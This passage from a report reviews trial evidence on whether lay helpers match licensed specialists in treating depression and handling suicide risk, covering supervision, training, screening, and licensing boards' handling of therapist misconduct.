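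The researchers randomly assigned 617 participants to non-specialists and 613 to specialists. The non-specialists were registered nurses, midwives and doulas (who support women through childbirth but don't give medical care). None had formal mental health training or had delivered psychotherapy. The specialists were psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers with at least five years' experience of psychotherapy.

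Licensed specialists had to pass competence tests, as non-specialists did. The trial's protocol, *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)* (Singla, Meltzer-Brody and colleagues, 2021), describes a four-day course for non-specialists and a three-day one for specialists. Both ended with a multiple-choice exam and a scored role play with an actor. Those who passed treated up to two practice patients over eight weeks, and only those whose work was still good enough went on to the trial.

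Of the 1,203 participants who stated a view, 61% preferred a specialist, 2% preferred a non-specialist, and the rest didn't mind. To limit the effect of these preferences, every helper used the title "SUMMIT treatment provider". This made the comparison fairer but may also have removed some of the confidence patients get from knowing they are seeing a psychologist.

The main outcome was the score on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 30, where higher scores mean worse symptoms. Participants needed a score of at least 10 to join and averaged just under 16 at the start. Three months after joining, the average was 9.27 in the non-specialist group and 8.91 in the specialist group. Among the most severely depressed, scores fell from about 22 to about 11 in both groups. Anxiety, satisfaction and participants' ratings of their relationship with the helper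 were also similar between the groups. About three quarters of participants were assigned to video sessions, partly because the pandemic had closed clinics, and video was noninferior to meeting in person.

Differences between the trial's 67 helpers accounted for only about 2% of the variation in final depression scores (95% confidence interval 0% to 8%). Among helpers who had all passed the same tests, it mattered little which one a patient saw. That leaves little room for a credential, or any other characteristic of the helper, to make a difference.

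### How narrowly SUMMIT passed

The specialists' advantage was 0.36 points (9.27 − 8.91). The researchers had set the noninferiority margin at 10% of the final score, or 0.89 points. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the difference was 0.86, which is 0.03 points below the margin, so the non-specialists met the noninferiority criterion.

That pass depended on debatable choices. The limit of 0.86 comes from a one-sided 95% interval, which allows a 5% risk of wrongly passing helpers who are worse by the full margin. The more usual two-sided 95% interval allows half that risk. Calculated from the published figures, it would run from about −0.24 to 0.96, with its upper end outside the margin.

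The protocol specified the stricter standard because the trial had two main comparisons (type of helper, and video against in-person sessions). The researchers later dropped it, arguing that no correction was necessary when both comparisons used the same outcome. The protocol also set the margin at 0.79 points, 10% of an expected score of 7.93. Participants ended up more depressed than expected, which widened the margin. On the unadjusted scores, the non-specialists would have failed with either the original margin or the stricter standard.

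An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, such as initial symptoms, gave an upper limit of 0.77, so by that analysis the non-specialists would pass with either change but not both.

Patients would be unlikely to notice differences this small. Earlier research suggests that a change on this scale matters to patients when it reaches about 4 points, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.5. Even the less favourable limit of 0.96 is below that range. SUMMIT is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for specialists in average symptoms, whether or not one accepts the word "noninferior".

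A noninferiority trial can also mislead when neither treatment works, because two ineffective treatments will look equally good. SUMMIT had no untreated group, and some of its participants would have recovered anyway. The researchers point out that people who attended at least one session finished with lower scores than those who attended none (8.98 against 11.03). This is weak evidence that the treatment worked, since people who never attend may differ in other ways, such as being more depressed or having less help at home. Other trials, including the one in Goa, provide better evidence because they found that behavioural activation worked better than usual care.

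### Serious events and suicidal thoughts in SUMMIT

SUMMIT defined harm more clearly than most of the trials in poorer countries. Serious adverse events included deaths, threats to the life of the mother, fetus or child, permanent damage and hospital admissions. Active suicidal intent, psychosis and mania counted as ordinary adverse events. The protocol had listed active suicidal ideation as serious, so the count of serious events depends partly on a change of definition. An independent board reviewed every case.

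By the three-month assessment, there had been 18 serious adverse events, including six fetal or infant deaths and eight hospital admissions, and two non-serious ones. The board judged that the trial had not directly caused any of them. Singla and colleagues report no statistical difference between specialists and non-specialists, but they give the separate counts only in a supplement.

With only 18 serious events, a test could detect only a very large difference between the groups. If the events had split evenly, nine in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from 0.4 to 2.5, so the non-specialists' true rate could still be more than twice the specialists'. Many of the events, such as fetal deaths, also had little to do with how well anyone delivered talking therapy.

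In *Behavioral Activation for Perinatal Suicide Ideation*, Kaliush, Molina and colleagues studied suicidal thoughts, which are common enough to compare. They analysed the 1,117 participants who attended at least one session and answered the weekly questionnaire at least once. The questionnaire's last item asks how often "the thought of harming myself has occurred to me" in the past seven days. During treatment, 264 people (24%) reported such thoughts at least once.

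The proportions with suicidal thoughts were 22% with non-specialists (123 of 553) and 25% with specialists (141 of 564). In the main statistical model, which followed each person's answers from week to week, the odds ratio for type of helper was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.80). If that ratio compares non-specialists with specialists, as the raw counts suggest, the odds of suicidal thoughts with a non-specialist could have been anywhere from 65% lower to 80% higher. Kaliush and colleagues describe this as "no differences", but the interval is too wide to show that the groups were alike.

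The raw counts are more reassuring. Their odds ratio is about 0.86, with a rough interval from 0.65 to 1.13, which makes a large excess of suicidal thoughts among non-specialists' patients unlikely. But this comparison ignores when the thoughts occurred and how severe they were. It also leaves out people who never attended a session, so the groups are no longer exactly those the researchers randomized.

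Over the whole trial, the odds of reporting suicidal thoughts fell by 25% with each session. The odds were 80% lower at three months than at any time during treatment, but this probably overstates the improvement, because participants had several chances to report such thoughts during treatment and only one at three months. Ten people either did not improve steadily or got worse towards the end. They were more likely to have already given birth and to have started with more severe symptoms of trauma and depression.

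SUMMIT also reduced its reliance on the helper's judgement. Participants answered a question about self-harm every week, and if they gave any answer other than "never", the helper had to ask a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts, intent and plans. The helpers in the Zurich role plays had to think of the follow-up questions themselves, and many didn't. If specialists are better at noticing unspoken danger, a weekly questionnaire would hide much of that advantage. The questionnaire would also be easy to build into software.

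### What SUMMIT could not separate

The two groups differed in supervision as well as credentials. The protocol gave non-specialists a weekly meeting with an expert. Once a month, the expert, the non-specialist and some of her peers also scored a recording of one of her sessions. Specialists could consult the expert when they wanted to. According to the final article, they also met one another for peer supervision weekly to monthly. Raters found that non-specialists followed the manual more closely, and Singla and colleagues think the non-specialists' supervision may be the reason. Experienced therapists may also have felt freer to depart from the manual.

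SUMMIT therefore compared supervised non-specialists with specialists who worked more independently. Perhaps a credential adds nothing to this treatment. Or perhaps it adds something, and supervision made up for its absence. For a clinic deciding whom to hire, the distinction hardly matters, because licensed therapists ordinarily do work without close supervision. It matters a great deal for a company that wants to cite SUMMIT in support of an app that nobody supervises. (Experiments that vary the supervision itself are better evidence on what it contributes.)

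Most of the non-specialists in SUMMIT probably had another kind of health credential. The protocol mentions only registered nurses and midwives, and doulas appear only in the final article. SUMMIT therefore provides little evidence about lay counsellors in the strict sense, and its results can't simply be combined with those from Goa. Even so, a doula who offered this treatment today at one of the trial's Illinois clinics would probably be breaking the state's 2025 law.

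SUMMIT compared specialists and non-specialists who had all passed the competence tests, so it can't show how often an ordinary psychologist or nurse would fail them. Supporters of licensing can argue that a licence at least screens out some people in ordinary practice, where nobody gives these tests. Opponents can reply that the tests seem to screen well enough that a licence adds little.

The trial excluded people with active suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or substance misuse. Some participants did have suicidal thoughts when they enrolled (15% of those Kaliush and colleagues analysed). But like the trials in Harare and Nairobi, it left out the emergencies in which a specialist's training is most likely to matter.

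Finally, the manual limited what the specialists could do. A psychiatrist who thought that a patient had bipolar disorder, or needed a different therapy, would ordinarily change the plan. In SUMMIT, researchers had already screened for mania and chosen the treatment. The trial therefore tested how well each group delivered behavioural activation to people it suited, but much of a specialist's training is in deciding whom it suits.

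### Junior workers and psychotherapists in England

In COBRA, an earlier English trial, the professionals used a more demanding therapy. *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression* (Richards, Ekers and colleagues, 2016) reports on the trial, which recruited 440 adults with major depression in Devon, Durham and Leeds. The researchers randomly assigned 221 to behavioural activation from junior mental health workers and 219 to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) from accredited psychotherapists. CBT works on patients' beliefs as well as their behaviour, and therapists need longer training to deliver it.

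The junior workers were graduates who had trained to support guided self-help and had worked in mental health for 18 months on average, but had no professional mental health qualification. The psychotherapists had held a postgraduate diploma in CBT for an average of 22 months. Both groups had five days of training for the trial, a competence assessment, and an hour of supervision every two weeks. The researchers judged one psychotherapist's competence unacceptable despite the diploma, so that therapist left the trial early. Patients could have up to 20 one-hour sessions, far more than in SUMMIT, and attended about 12 on average.

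After a year, both groups averaged 8.4 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, down from about 17.5. The difference was 0.1 points, with a two-sided 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 1.5. The non-inferiority margin was 1.9 points, half the average benefit of behavioural activation in earlier trials. The whole interval fell within that margin, so COBRA passed by a stricter statistical standard than SUMMIT used. The result was almost the same among patients who completed at least eight sessions. Of the patients researchers could assess, 66% in each group had recovered. Behavioural activation cost about a fifth less to provide.

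COBRA's harm figures do not suggest that the junior workers were more dangerous. Three of their patients overdosed or harmed themselves, compared with eight of the psychotherapists' patients. A rough interval for the ratio runs from 0.1 to 1.5, so the difference could be due to chance. One of the junior workers' patients also died of multidrug toxicity, a death the researchers classed as unrelated to the trial. The safety analysis covered only people with complete data. More patients were missing from the one-year assessment in the junior workers' group (46, against 30), so the analysis may have missed more harm in that group.

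COBRA gave both groups equal supervision but different treatments, whereas SUMMIT used the same treatment but supervised the groups differently. In COBRA, psychotherapists might have got better results than the junior workers with behavioural activation, or their skill might have made up for CBT being the weaker treatment. Neither possibility seems very likely, given how closely the results agree. To isolate the effect of the credential, a trial would have to give both kinds of helper the same treatment and supervision. We would still learn little about suicide attempts unless it included thousands of patients. COBRA also excluded people who were acutely suicidal or had attempted suicide in the previous two months.

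### Volunteers and professionals on suicide helplines

Helplines exist to help suicidal people, so they can't screen them out. They provide some of the only evidence on how helpers without credentials deal with the emergencies that trials exclude. *Comparison of the effects of telephone suicide prevention help* (Mishara, Daigle and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies in which researchers listened silently to live calls and scored them.

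The first study compared US centres that used only paid professionals, only lay volunteers or a mixture, across 1,431 calls. Helpers at volunteer centres assessed suicide risk more often and showed callers more empathy and respect, and their calls had significantly better outcome ratings. But *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reports that helpers didn't ask about suicidal thoughts in half of the calls, and that 15.6% of calls fell below minimum standards. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill themselves. In two others, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue. The review doesn't break these failures down by type of helper.

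This study doesn't show that volunteers are better than professionals, because callers weren't randomly assigned to centres and the centres differ in much besides their staff. If a professional centre were also its county's psychiatric emergency line, for example, it would get more callers who are psychotic or drunk, and its calls would end badly more often even if its staff were excellent. A volunteer centre might also choose its recruits more carefully or train them better. Randomization would even out such differences on average, but researchers comparing centres can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

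The number of calls also makes the study look more precise than it is. All the helpers at a centre share the same training, rules and managers, so researchers learn much less about volunteers in general from a hundred calls to one centre than from one call to each of a hundred centres. The researchers also compared types of staff only afterwards, using data they already had. A helpline with both kinds of helper could run a much better test by having its phone system randomly assign each caller to a volunteer or a professional on the same shift.

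In the second study, 90 volunteers and 39 paid staff answered 1,206 calls to five suicide prevention centres in Quebec. Mishara and colleagues found no significant differences in outcomes between the two groups. Hoffberg and colleagues rate this study, too, as having a high risk of bias.

They also describe a less favourable result for volunteers, from a study by Gould and colleagues of 491 calls to the US national suicide line in 2012, all from people at imminent risk. Volunteers had less than half the odds of arranging an emergency rescue with the caller's cooperation, and more than twice the odds of sending one without it. An unwanted emergency visit may save a caller's life, but it may also frighten them out of ever calling again. The figures come from the helpers' own reports, and volunteers may have had less cooperative callers.

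In Quebec, helpers' experience on the phones seems to have mattered more than whether they were paid. Callers' suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls taken by volunteers and paid staff with more than 140 hours of call experience, compared with 12.2% of calls taken by less experienced helpers. But some of this difference may arise because helpers who are bad at the work, or upset by it, leave before they reach 140 hours.

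## Which part did the protecting: protocol, training or supervision?

The programme in the Goa trial selected, trained, tested and supervised the counsellors who saw depressed patients. The counsellors worked from a manual and could refer patients to a doctor. The trial compared this whole package with usual care, so its result can't show how much each part contributed. Anyone who wants to run a cheaper or automated version needs to know which parts they could drop without putting people at risk.

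To find out which part protected patients, researchers need experiments that vary one part and keep the others the same. They have most often varied supervision, but nearly always among professional therapists, and they have mostly measured symptoms. A part that does little for the average patient may still protect the rare patient in danger, and these experiments would miss that protection.

### Therapists with and without a supervisor

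Bambling and colleagues published the best-known experiment on supervision in 2006. Experienced therapists attended a 16-hour workshop on problem-solving therapy, the method behind the Friendship Bench, and then treated patients with major depression for eight sessions. *Educating Psychotherapy Supervisors* reports that the researchers randomly assigned patients to therapists who had either eight supervision sessions or none. Supervision focused on the relationship between therapist and patient. Some supervisors taught skills for building it, while others discussed how it was developing.

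Patients whose therapists were supervised finished less depressed, were more satisfied and dropped out less often. Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, calculated a benefit of 0.50 standard deviations for the skills version of supervision (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.99) and 0.76 for the other version (0.28 to 1.24). These effects look too large, because it would be surprising if supervising a therapist helped patients more than having a therapist at all. In Karyotaki and colleagues' pooled trials, lay treatment lowered depression by only 0.32 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups.

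*Empirical research in clinical supervision* reports that, oddly, the groups already differed after the first therapy session, when supervisors had had almost nothing to correct. The supervised therapists had apparently attended a preparatory session before treatment, which may have left them better prepared or just more motivated. Each group also had fewer than 40 patients.

Later trials have been less encouraging. *Educating Psychotherapy Supervisors* also describes a 2010 trial in which mental health nurses had either a year of group supervision or none. Neither the quality of care nor patients' satisfaction differed significantly. The supervision groups met only once a month, for an hour at most, so the trial may show only that brief, infrequent supervision has little effect.

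Martino and colleagues (2016) compared the usual supervision for addiction counsellors with structured supervision in motivational interviewing, a way of drawing out people's own reasons to change. The structured supervision cost more and improved the counsellors' skills more, as scored by raters. The greater improvement in skills did not lead to more days free of drugs or alcohol for their patients; the difference was −0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.14.

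*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent attempt to combine such studies. Across nine comparisons, supervision lowered patients' symptoms by 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.48 to zero. That would be about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9, a worthwhile addition to a treatment that itself improves scores by about two points. But Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, and a third of the comparisons were between two kinds of supervision, which would tend to hide a benefit. Supervision might do more for lay counsellors with only a week's training, but the review excluded studies of them, so it can't confirm this.

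Two of the trials in their review bear on the kind of supervision used in programmes like Goa's. Monson and colleagues found that consultation was barely better than no supervision when it included listening to recordings. They suggested that listening left less time to discuss cases. In Goa, the recording took up about half of a 90-minute meeting. Andersson and colleagues randomized patients instead of therapists, so each therapist discussed some cases with a supervisor and not others. Patients whose cases were discussed did no better than the others. But the therapists may have applied what they learned to all their patients, in which case the trial would have missed even a large benefit from supervision.

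Most training programmes require supervision, but there is surprisingly little evidence that it makes therapists more effective. *Beyond the "Acid Test"* reports that researchers had published only nine evaluations of this by 1997, all of poor quality, and that reviewers a decade later saw little progress.

### Supervision and harm

These studies provide even less evidence about safety. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* has a column for negative effects in its table of 19 publications, but only one entry, for Martino and colleagues' trial, gives a count of adverse events. There were 27, and the researchers judged all of them unrelated to the trial.

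The evidence for supervision is better in medicine. Snowdon and colleagues cite an earlier review that linked supervision to fewer deaths and other bad outcomes in surgery and similar high-risk procedures. But a senior surgeon watching an operation can step in before a mistake injures the patient, while a supervisor who hears about a counselling session the following week can only correct the counsellor before the next session or call the client, when it may be too late.

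Some therapy supervisors watch sessions live and send written comments to a screen that only the therapist can see. Schreyer and colleagues report that earlier reviews found this better than no supervision and about as good as ordinary supervision. But the outcomes were mainly therapists' skills, and nobody seems to have tested whether live supervision prevents emergencies.

Supervision may still protect clients by getting helpers to follow rules. Snowdon and colleagues found that it improved the process of care in 12 of 14 studies, including several in African clinics where nurses followed treatment guidelines more closely after supervision began. Most of these studies compared the same clinics before and after, so other changes may have contributed. If a programme requires counsellors to ask about suicide and to phone someone when the answer is yes, following those rules more closely could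 make clients safer even if average depression scores don't change.

### Training for suicide helplines

The best experiment on training comes from the US national suicide line. In a trial published in 2013, Gould and colleagues randomized the order in which call centres received Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training, a two-day workshop, and compared centres that had already trained their counsellors with centres still waiting. Monitors listened silently to 1,507 calls from suicidal people at 17 centres.

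Callers who spoke to trained counsellors were more likely to seem less suicidal, less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call. Yet the counsellors behaved much as they had before the training in most respects, and they did not assess suicide risk more thoroughly. Callers' improvement was linked to specific techniques the workshop taught, such as exploring a caller's reasons for living and the friends or relatives who might help.

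Two days of training therefore improved conversations with callers in the kind of emergency that most trials of lay counselling exclude. It did not improve risk assessment, which escalation depends on. Monitors rated callers only during the call, and a caller who sounds hopeful by the end may still be at risk later.

After WHO's EQUIP course, however, far fewer trainees did something harmful when an actor raised self-harm. The study had no untrained comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from having done the role play before. Still, a short course may be better at stopping people from saying harmful things than at getting them to ask the difficult questions.

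### Alerts when a client gets worse

A supervisor who relies on a therapist's account won't hear about a decline the therapist hasn't noticed. Feedback systems are meant to catch such declines. Patients regularly fill in a short questionnaire, and the therapist sees the scores, often with a warning if the patient is getting worse. A 2021 meta-analysis by de Jong and colleagues found that this feedback reduced symptoms by about 0.15 standard deviations on average, with a similar benefit for patients who were not progressing as expected.

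Sending the scores to the supervisor as well has not clearly helped. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* describes two trials. Grossl and colleagues (2014) studied 138 patients and found no significant difference in their outcomes, although the therapists liked their supervision more. Davidson and colleagues (2017) sent scores and warnings to both therapist and supervisor in one group, and only scores to the therapist in the other. Patients in the group without warnings ended up less distressed, but they also had more sessions. The trial had only 41 patients, and many patients and therapists dropped out, so it is weak evidence that warnings do harm, though it does suggest that a warning isn't enough.

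The Friendship Bench required assessment by a psychiatrist after a rise of even one point in a client's score. Unlike a warning, which someone must decide how to act on, this rule doesn't depend on a busy person's judgement, and it seems more likely to prevent harm than a chart of scores. The Harare trial tested the rule only in combination with the rest of the programme.

### An app that carried the manual

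When peers delivered the Thinking Healthy Programme in earlier trials in India and Pakistan, the results were disappointing. In *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers*, Rahman, Malik and colleagues (2025) gave new peers an app that carried most of the programme's content. They randomly assigned 70 villages near Rawalpindi, Pakistan, to this version or the standard one, and enrolled 980 pregnant women with a current major depressive episode.

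The app runs on a tablet or smartphone and works offline during sessions. Animated characters act out problems that depressed women in the area commonly face, along with possible solutions. The peer visits a woman at home, chooses scenes that fit her situation and plays them. The app stops at set points so that the woman and the peer, sometimes with the woman's family, can discuss how a scene applies to her life. A woman whose mother-in-law criticises everything she does might watch a character deal with the same thing, then talk about whom in her household she could ask for help. The app teaches the cognitive behavioural techniques, and the peer listens, offers support and helps the woman use them.

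The peers were local mothers with 10 to 16 years of schooling and no health care experience. They trained for 18 hours, partly in empathic listening. The standard version used community health workers, who had completed 15 months of general health training and then took a five-day course in the programme. Both versions had eight sessions.

| | Peers with the app | Health workers with the manual |
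|---|---|---|
| Who trained them | Experienced peers | Mental health specialists |
| Who supervised them | Experienced peers, whom a specialist supervised in online groups | Specialists, for half a day each month |
| Recovered three months after birth | 92.3% | 83.5% |

The noninferiority margin was 10 percentage points. The app group did better by 8.9 points, and even the unfavourable end of the interval was 4.3 points in its favour, so the app easily met the noninferiority criterion. By six months the gap had shrunk to about three points, which could be due to chance.

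We can't tell from the trial whether the protocol provided most of the protection. Peers did much better once software delivered it, but the trial also changed the helpers, their training and their supervisors. The peers saw only about six women each on average, and may have been keener than health workers with many other duties. There was also no untreated group. In the original trial, 47% of women recovered with enhanced usual care, so a rate above 90% probably reflects a real benefit, but the two trials took place well over a decade apart.

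The trial supports the narrower conclusion that helpers with little training can match more experienced ones, and specialists can supervise from a greater distance, when software keeps the technical content consistent. Rahman and colleagues say that peers still need to work within an official or charitable organisation, "under the overall supervision of a certified professional", and with a way to refer women to health services. Their app also played scenes that people had written and checked in advance, while a peer sat beside the user. A chatbot that composes its own replies to someone who is alone lacks both controls.

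The article reports that the treatment caused no adverse events in either group. Two women, one in each group, got worse because of domestic violence, and staff referred both to a public health facility. The programme had chosen not to screen for domestic violence. Women also left the trial if they miscarried or lost their baby, and 78 had left for this reason by the three-month assessment (31 in the app group and 47 in the other). A depressed woman who loses a child may be in more danger than almost anyone else in the study, but the results don't show what happened to these women.

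### Why following the manual predicts so little

Patients whose counsellors follow the protocol closely often do no better than other patients, although we would expect them to if the protocol protected patients. Schreyer and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Webb and colleagues found average correlations close to zero between patients' outcomes and both adherence to the manual and competence in delivering it. A smaller meta-analysis by Zarafonitis and colleagues found a slight link for competence and none for adherence. Adherence also didn't predict improvement in Bambling and colleagues' trial. In SUMMIT, non-specialists followed the manual more closely than specialists but didn't get better results.

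Part of the explanation is measurement error. An observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 means no error. If the true correlation between fidelity and improvement is 0.30, and the fidelity scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the depression scale 0.8, the expected observed correlation is only 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.19. Therapists also vary from one session to the next. Ohio State University's *Therapist competence matters and more for some patients than others* describes a study in which even highly trained therapists quite often scored below average. A single recording a month could easily miss this variation. Competence did predict improvement in the same study, though after 16 weeks the link held on only one of two depression measures.

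Trials also cover a narrow range of fidelity. Programmes reject trainees who can't deliver the treatment and correct those who drift from it, so nearly everyone who remains is reasonably good. Comparing a counsellor who scores 3.2 out of 4 with one who scores 3.6 reveals little about someone who has never seen the manual. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Counsellors may depart from the manual when a patient is doing badly, which would make departures look harmful even if they helped. If counsellors depart from it mainly when they see a better way to help, departures would look beneficial instead.

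The specific techniques may matter less than their designers believe, and patients may improve mostly because someone takes their problems seriously and gives them a plan. The evidence doesn't rule this out. If so, showing that a system followed its manual perfectly would prove little.

An average fidelity score is the wrong measure of safety. A counsellor could follow 24 of 25 items well, miss a remark about suicide, and still get a high score. The ENACT scale is better for this purpose because good marks on other items can't hide a harmful behaviour.

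### Task dumping in South African clinics

Most of the evidence above comes from studies in which the planned support was provided. For *Task Sharing or Task Dumping*, Jacobs, Myers and colleagues (2020) interviewed 18 counsellors in South African clinics about how such support worked during an ordinary working day. The counsellors were delivering a three-session treatment for depression and problem drinking to patients with HIV or diabetes, as part of a larger trial.

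The planned supervision was excellent. Each counsellor was to have up to an hour a week with a registered psychological counsellor, who listened to session recordings and scored them beforehand. A psychologist supervised the supervisor every week. The trial offered the same arrangement to two groups of counsellors. It added "dedicated" counsellors to the clinic's staff for this work alone, while "designated" counsellors took it on alongside their existing job of helping patients keep to their HIV medication.

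All ten designated counsellors had trouble keeping to the supervision schedule. When the waiting room was full, they saw patients instead of attending supervision. One said that an hour with a single patient left her colleagues with perhaps 20 or 30 more people to see. Many felt that the clinics were dumping extra work on them without extra pay. The dedicated counsellors had time for supervision but often no private room for it.

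Counsellors in both groups said that staff walked in on counselling sessions with questions or requests. A woman who is about to mention that her husband beats her, or that she has thought about dying, may well stop when a nurse opens the door. Neither the counsellor nor her supervisor would then know that the case needed escalating.

Jacobs and colleagues did not measure clients' outcomes or harm, so their study can't show that anyone suffered. It may also understate the problem. Eleven of the 29 counsellors they invited declined because of work, and those were presumably among the busiest. The researchers acknowledge that the counsellors who took part may have been more satisfied than the rest with their training and supervision.

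The counsellors who did get supervision valued it, partly for reasons that have little to do with checking their work. One said that she used to "take on the whole world" and had learned to look after herself too. The counsellors needed more emotional support than the researchers had expected. Software won't burn out, so it could do without this part of supervision, but the people who review its conversations may well need it.

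### Who gets in, and where the others go

Rules on whom to treat and when to refer may explain much of the safety that researchers credit to counsellors. In an invented example, 1,000 people seek help from a lay programme. Fifty have suicidal intent, and 10% of them will attempt suicide within three months. Among the other 950, the rate is 0.5%. The programme can expect about ten attempts, five from each group. If it turns away the 50, it halves the attempts among its clients without changing its manual, training or supervision. A service that copied all three but admitted everyone would have roughly twice the programme's rate of attempts.

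The trials in Harare and Nairobi, SUMMIT and COBRA all excluded people in acute danger, which must account for part of their good safety record. Exclusion can't account for all of it. The trial in Goa had no such rule, yet found no excess of serious events among counselled patients, and the Friendship Bench helped people who had suicidal thoughts without intent. Lay counsellors can evidently help some people at raised risk when specialists are close by.

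Screening makes a programme's figures look better whether or not it makes anyone safer. The 50 people in the example are just as likely to attempt suicide after being turned away, unless somebody else treats them. The Friendship Bench could send such people to specialists in the same city. Where the nearest psychiatrist is a day's travel away, turning people away might improve only the programme's figures.

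None of the experiments above varied screening or referral. Assigning people with suicidal intent to stay with a lay counsellor would be unethical, but researchers could test other variations. For example, they could randomly assign clinics to refer patients after either a one-point or a five-point rise in symptom score, or to give patients either a phone number or an escorted handover. They could then record who reached specialist care and what happened to them.

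| Ingredient | Best evidence | Does it bear on symptoms or harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Rahman and colleagues: with an app carrying the content, peers did at least as well as health workers, though training and supervision changed too | Symptoms. The trial found no harm from treatment but stopped following women who lost a baby |
| Training | Gould and colleagues' helpline trial: suicidal callers seemed better by the end of calls with trained counsellors | Both, but only during the call. Risk assessment did not improve |
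| Supervision | Schreyer and colleagues: a small average benefit that may be zero, from studies without lay counsellors | Symptoms. Studies of therapy rarely recorded harm |
| Feedback on worsening clients | De Jong and colleagues: a small average benefit; no clear gain from also telling the supervisor | Mostly symptoms. The Friendship Bench's automatic referral is aimed at harm, but its trial did not test it separately |
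| Screening and referral | Indirect: most of the trials with good safety records kept out people in acute danger | Harm, probably a good deal, but no experiment described here varied it |

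## Does licensing protect the public in ordinary practice?

The researchers in Goa counted deaths, suicide attempts and hospital admissions, but they probably would not have found out if a counsellor had borrowed money from a patient or begun a sexual relationship with her. Trials of talking therapy provide little evidence about misconduct, fraud or redress. The case for licensing is strongest on these matters, because policing conduct is a licensing board's job.

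### From complaint to sanction in California

California's Board of Behavioral Sciences oversees family therapists, clinical social workers, professional counsellors and educational psychologists. In mid-2025 it had 134,063 active licences and registrations, according to the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *2024–2025 Annual Report*. The registrations belong to trainees still completing their supervised hours.

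When a complaint arrives, staff either close it or pass it to an investigator, usually within days. The board can issue a citation and a fine for a lesser violation. It refers serious cases to the state's Attorney General, whose lawyers represent the licensing boards (California Department of Justice, *2026 Annual Report*, 2026). The lawyers file an accusation, a formal list of charges. The therapist can then settle or go to a hearing to contest the charges.

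| Stage, July 2024 to June 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 3,302 |
| Closed without investigation | 820 |
| Sent for investigation | 2,478 |
| Citations with a fine | 99 |
| Cases opened for formal discipline | 82 |
| Final disciplinary orders | 44 |

Of the 44 orders, 24 put the practitioner on probation, 12 recorded the surrender of a licence, 7 revoked a licence and 1 was a public reprimand. There was about one order for every 75 complaints and one for every 3,000 licences and registrations. These ratios are approximate because many of the orders arose from complaints made in earlier years.

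The board dealt with most complaints in an average of 69 days, but cases that ended in formal discipline took an average of 441 days. It sought no orders to suspend or restrict anyone's practice in the meantime, so most of these therapists could presumably keep seeing clients for more than a year. It collected almost $90,000 from practitioners towards its own costs but ordered no restitution to clients, who have to sue if they want compensation.

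A board with a low rate of discipline isn't necessarily lenient, since many complaints may be mistaken or outside its powers. The Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review (2024) reports that the state substantiated a quarter of complaints against psychologists from 2018 to 2022, an average of 12 out of 48 a year. The Arizona Board of Behavioral Health Examiners (2025) reports that 36% of its outcomes in 2024 were consent agreements, in which the practitioner accepts the board's terms without a full hearing. Differences in how boards count and handle complaints probably explain the gap between Arizona and California better than much worse therapists in Arizona would, which makes the boards' figures a poor guide to how dangerous therapists are.

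Boards also vary in quality. Staff of the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission (2018), which reviews state agencies, called the psychology board "a well-functioning agency" but found significant problems remaining among the state's behavioural health boards.

### Harm done by licensed therapists

The Utah office lists negligence, sexual misconduct, criminal conduct, substance use and failure to release records among the common substantiated complaints against behavioural health licensees, all of whom had met the state's entry requirements.

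Surveys suggest that boards hear about only some of the misconduct. Kenneth Pope's *Sex Between Therapists and Clients* (2001) pooled eight national surveys in which about 7% of male therapists and 1.5% of female therapists in the US admitted sexual contact with at least one client. Later surveys found lower rates. New criminal laws against such contact in several states may explain some of the decline by deterring therapists, but therapists may also have become less willing to admit it.

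If we optimistically assume that the share has since fallen to 1% over a 30-year career, California's roughly 95,000 fully licensed practitioners would include about 950 offenders, or about 30 new ones each year. The board's 44 orders covered misconduct of every kind, and many probably involved alcohol or drugs, since 125 practitioners on probation had to take drug tests. The board therefore probably misses many of these offenders.

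Most harm from therapy happens without misconduct. A disciplinary board has no grounds to punish a competent, honest therapist whose treatment happens to make someone worse. Crawford and colleagues (2016), in *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment*, surveyed 14,587 people who had received therapy in England and Wales, and 5.2% reported lasting bad effects. The survey can't show how many would have got worse anyway.

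Licensed clinicians have also used treatments that their professions later rejected. In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists used hypnosis and drugs to "recover" memories of childhood abuse that had never happened. One of the best known was Bennett Braun, a psychiatrist at a Chicago teaching hospital. A former patient accused him of convincing her that she had belonged to a satanic cult, and in 1997 she received a $10.6 million settlement. Illinois did not suspend his licence until 1999, two years after the settlement and about seven years after her treatment ended. The suspension lasted two years, and he later practised in Montana. His credentials probably made the false memories more believable.

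Conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, is another example. Justia's *2020 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2020) shows that Colorado defined it as a treatment by licensed practitioners. The legislature had to name the treatment because a licence to practise therapy did not exclude it. The licence did let the state enforce a ban, since a board could discipline anyone who ignored it. In Britain, NHS England's *Guidance on NHS registration requirements for use of psychological professions titles* warns that a practitioner's registration does not imply that evidence supports their methods. A protocol that researchers have tested protects patients from bad treatment better than a credential does.

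### Colorado's register of unlicensed psychotherapists

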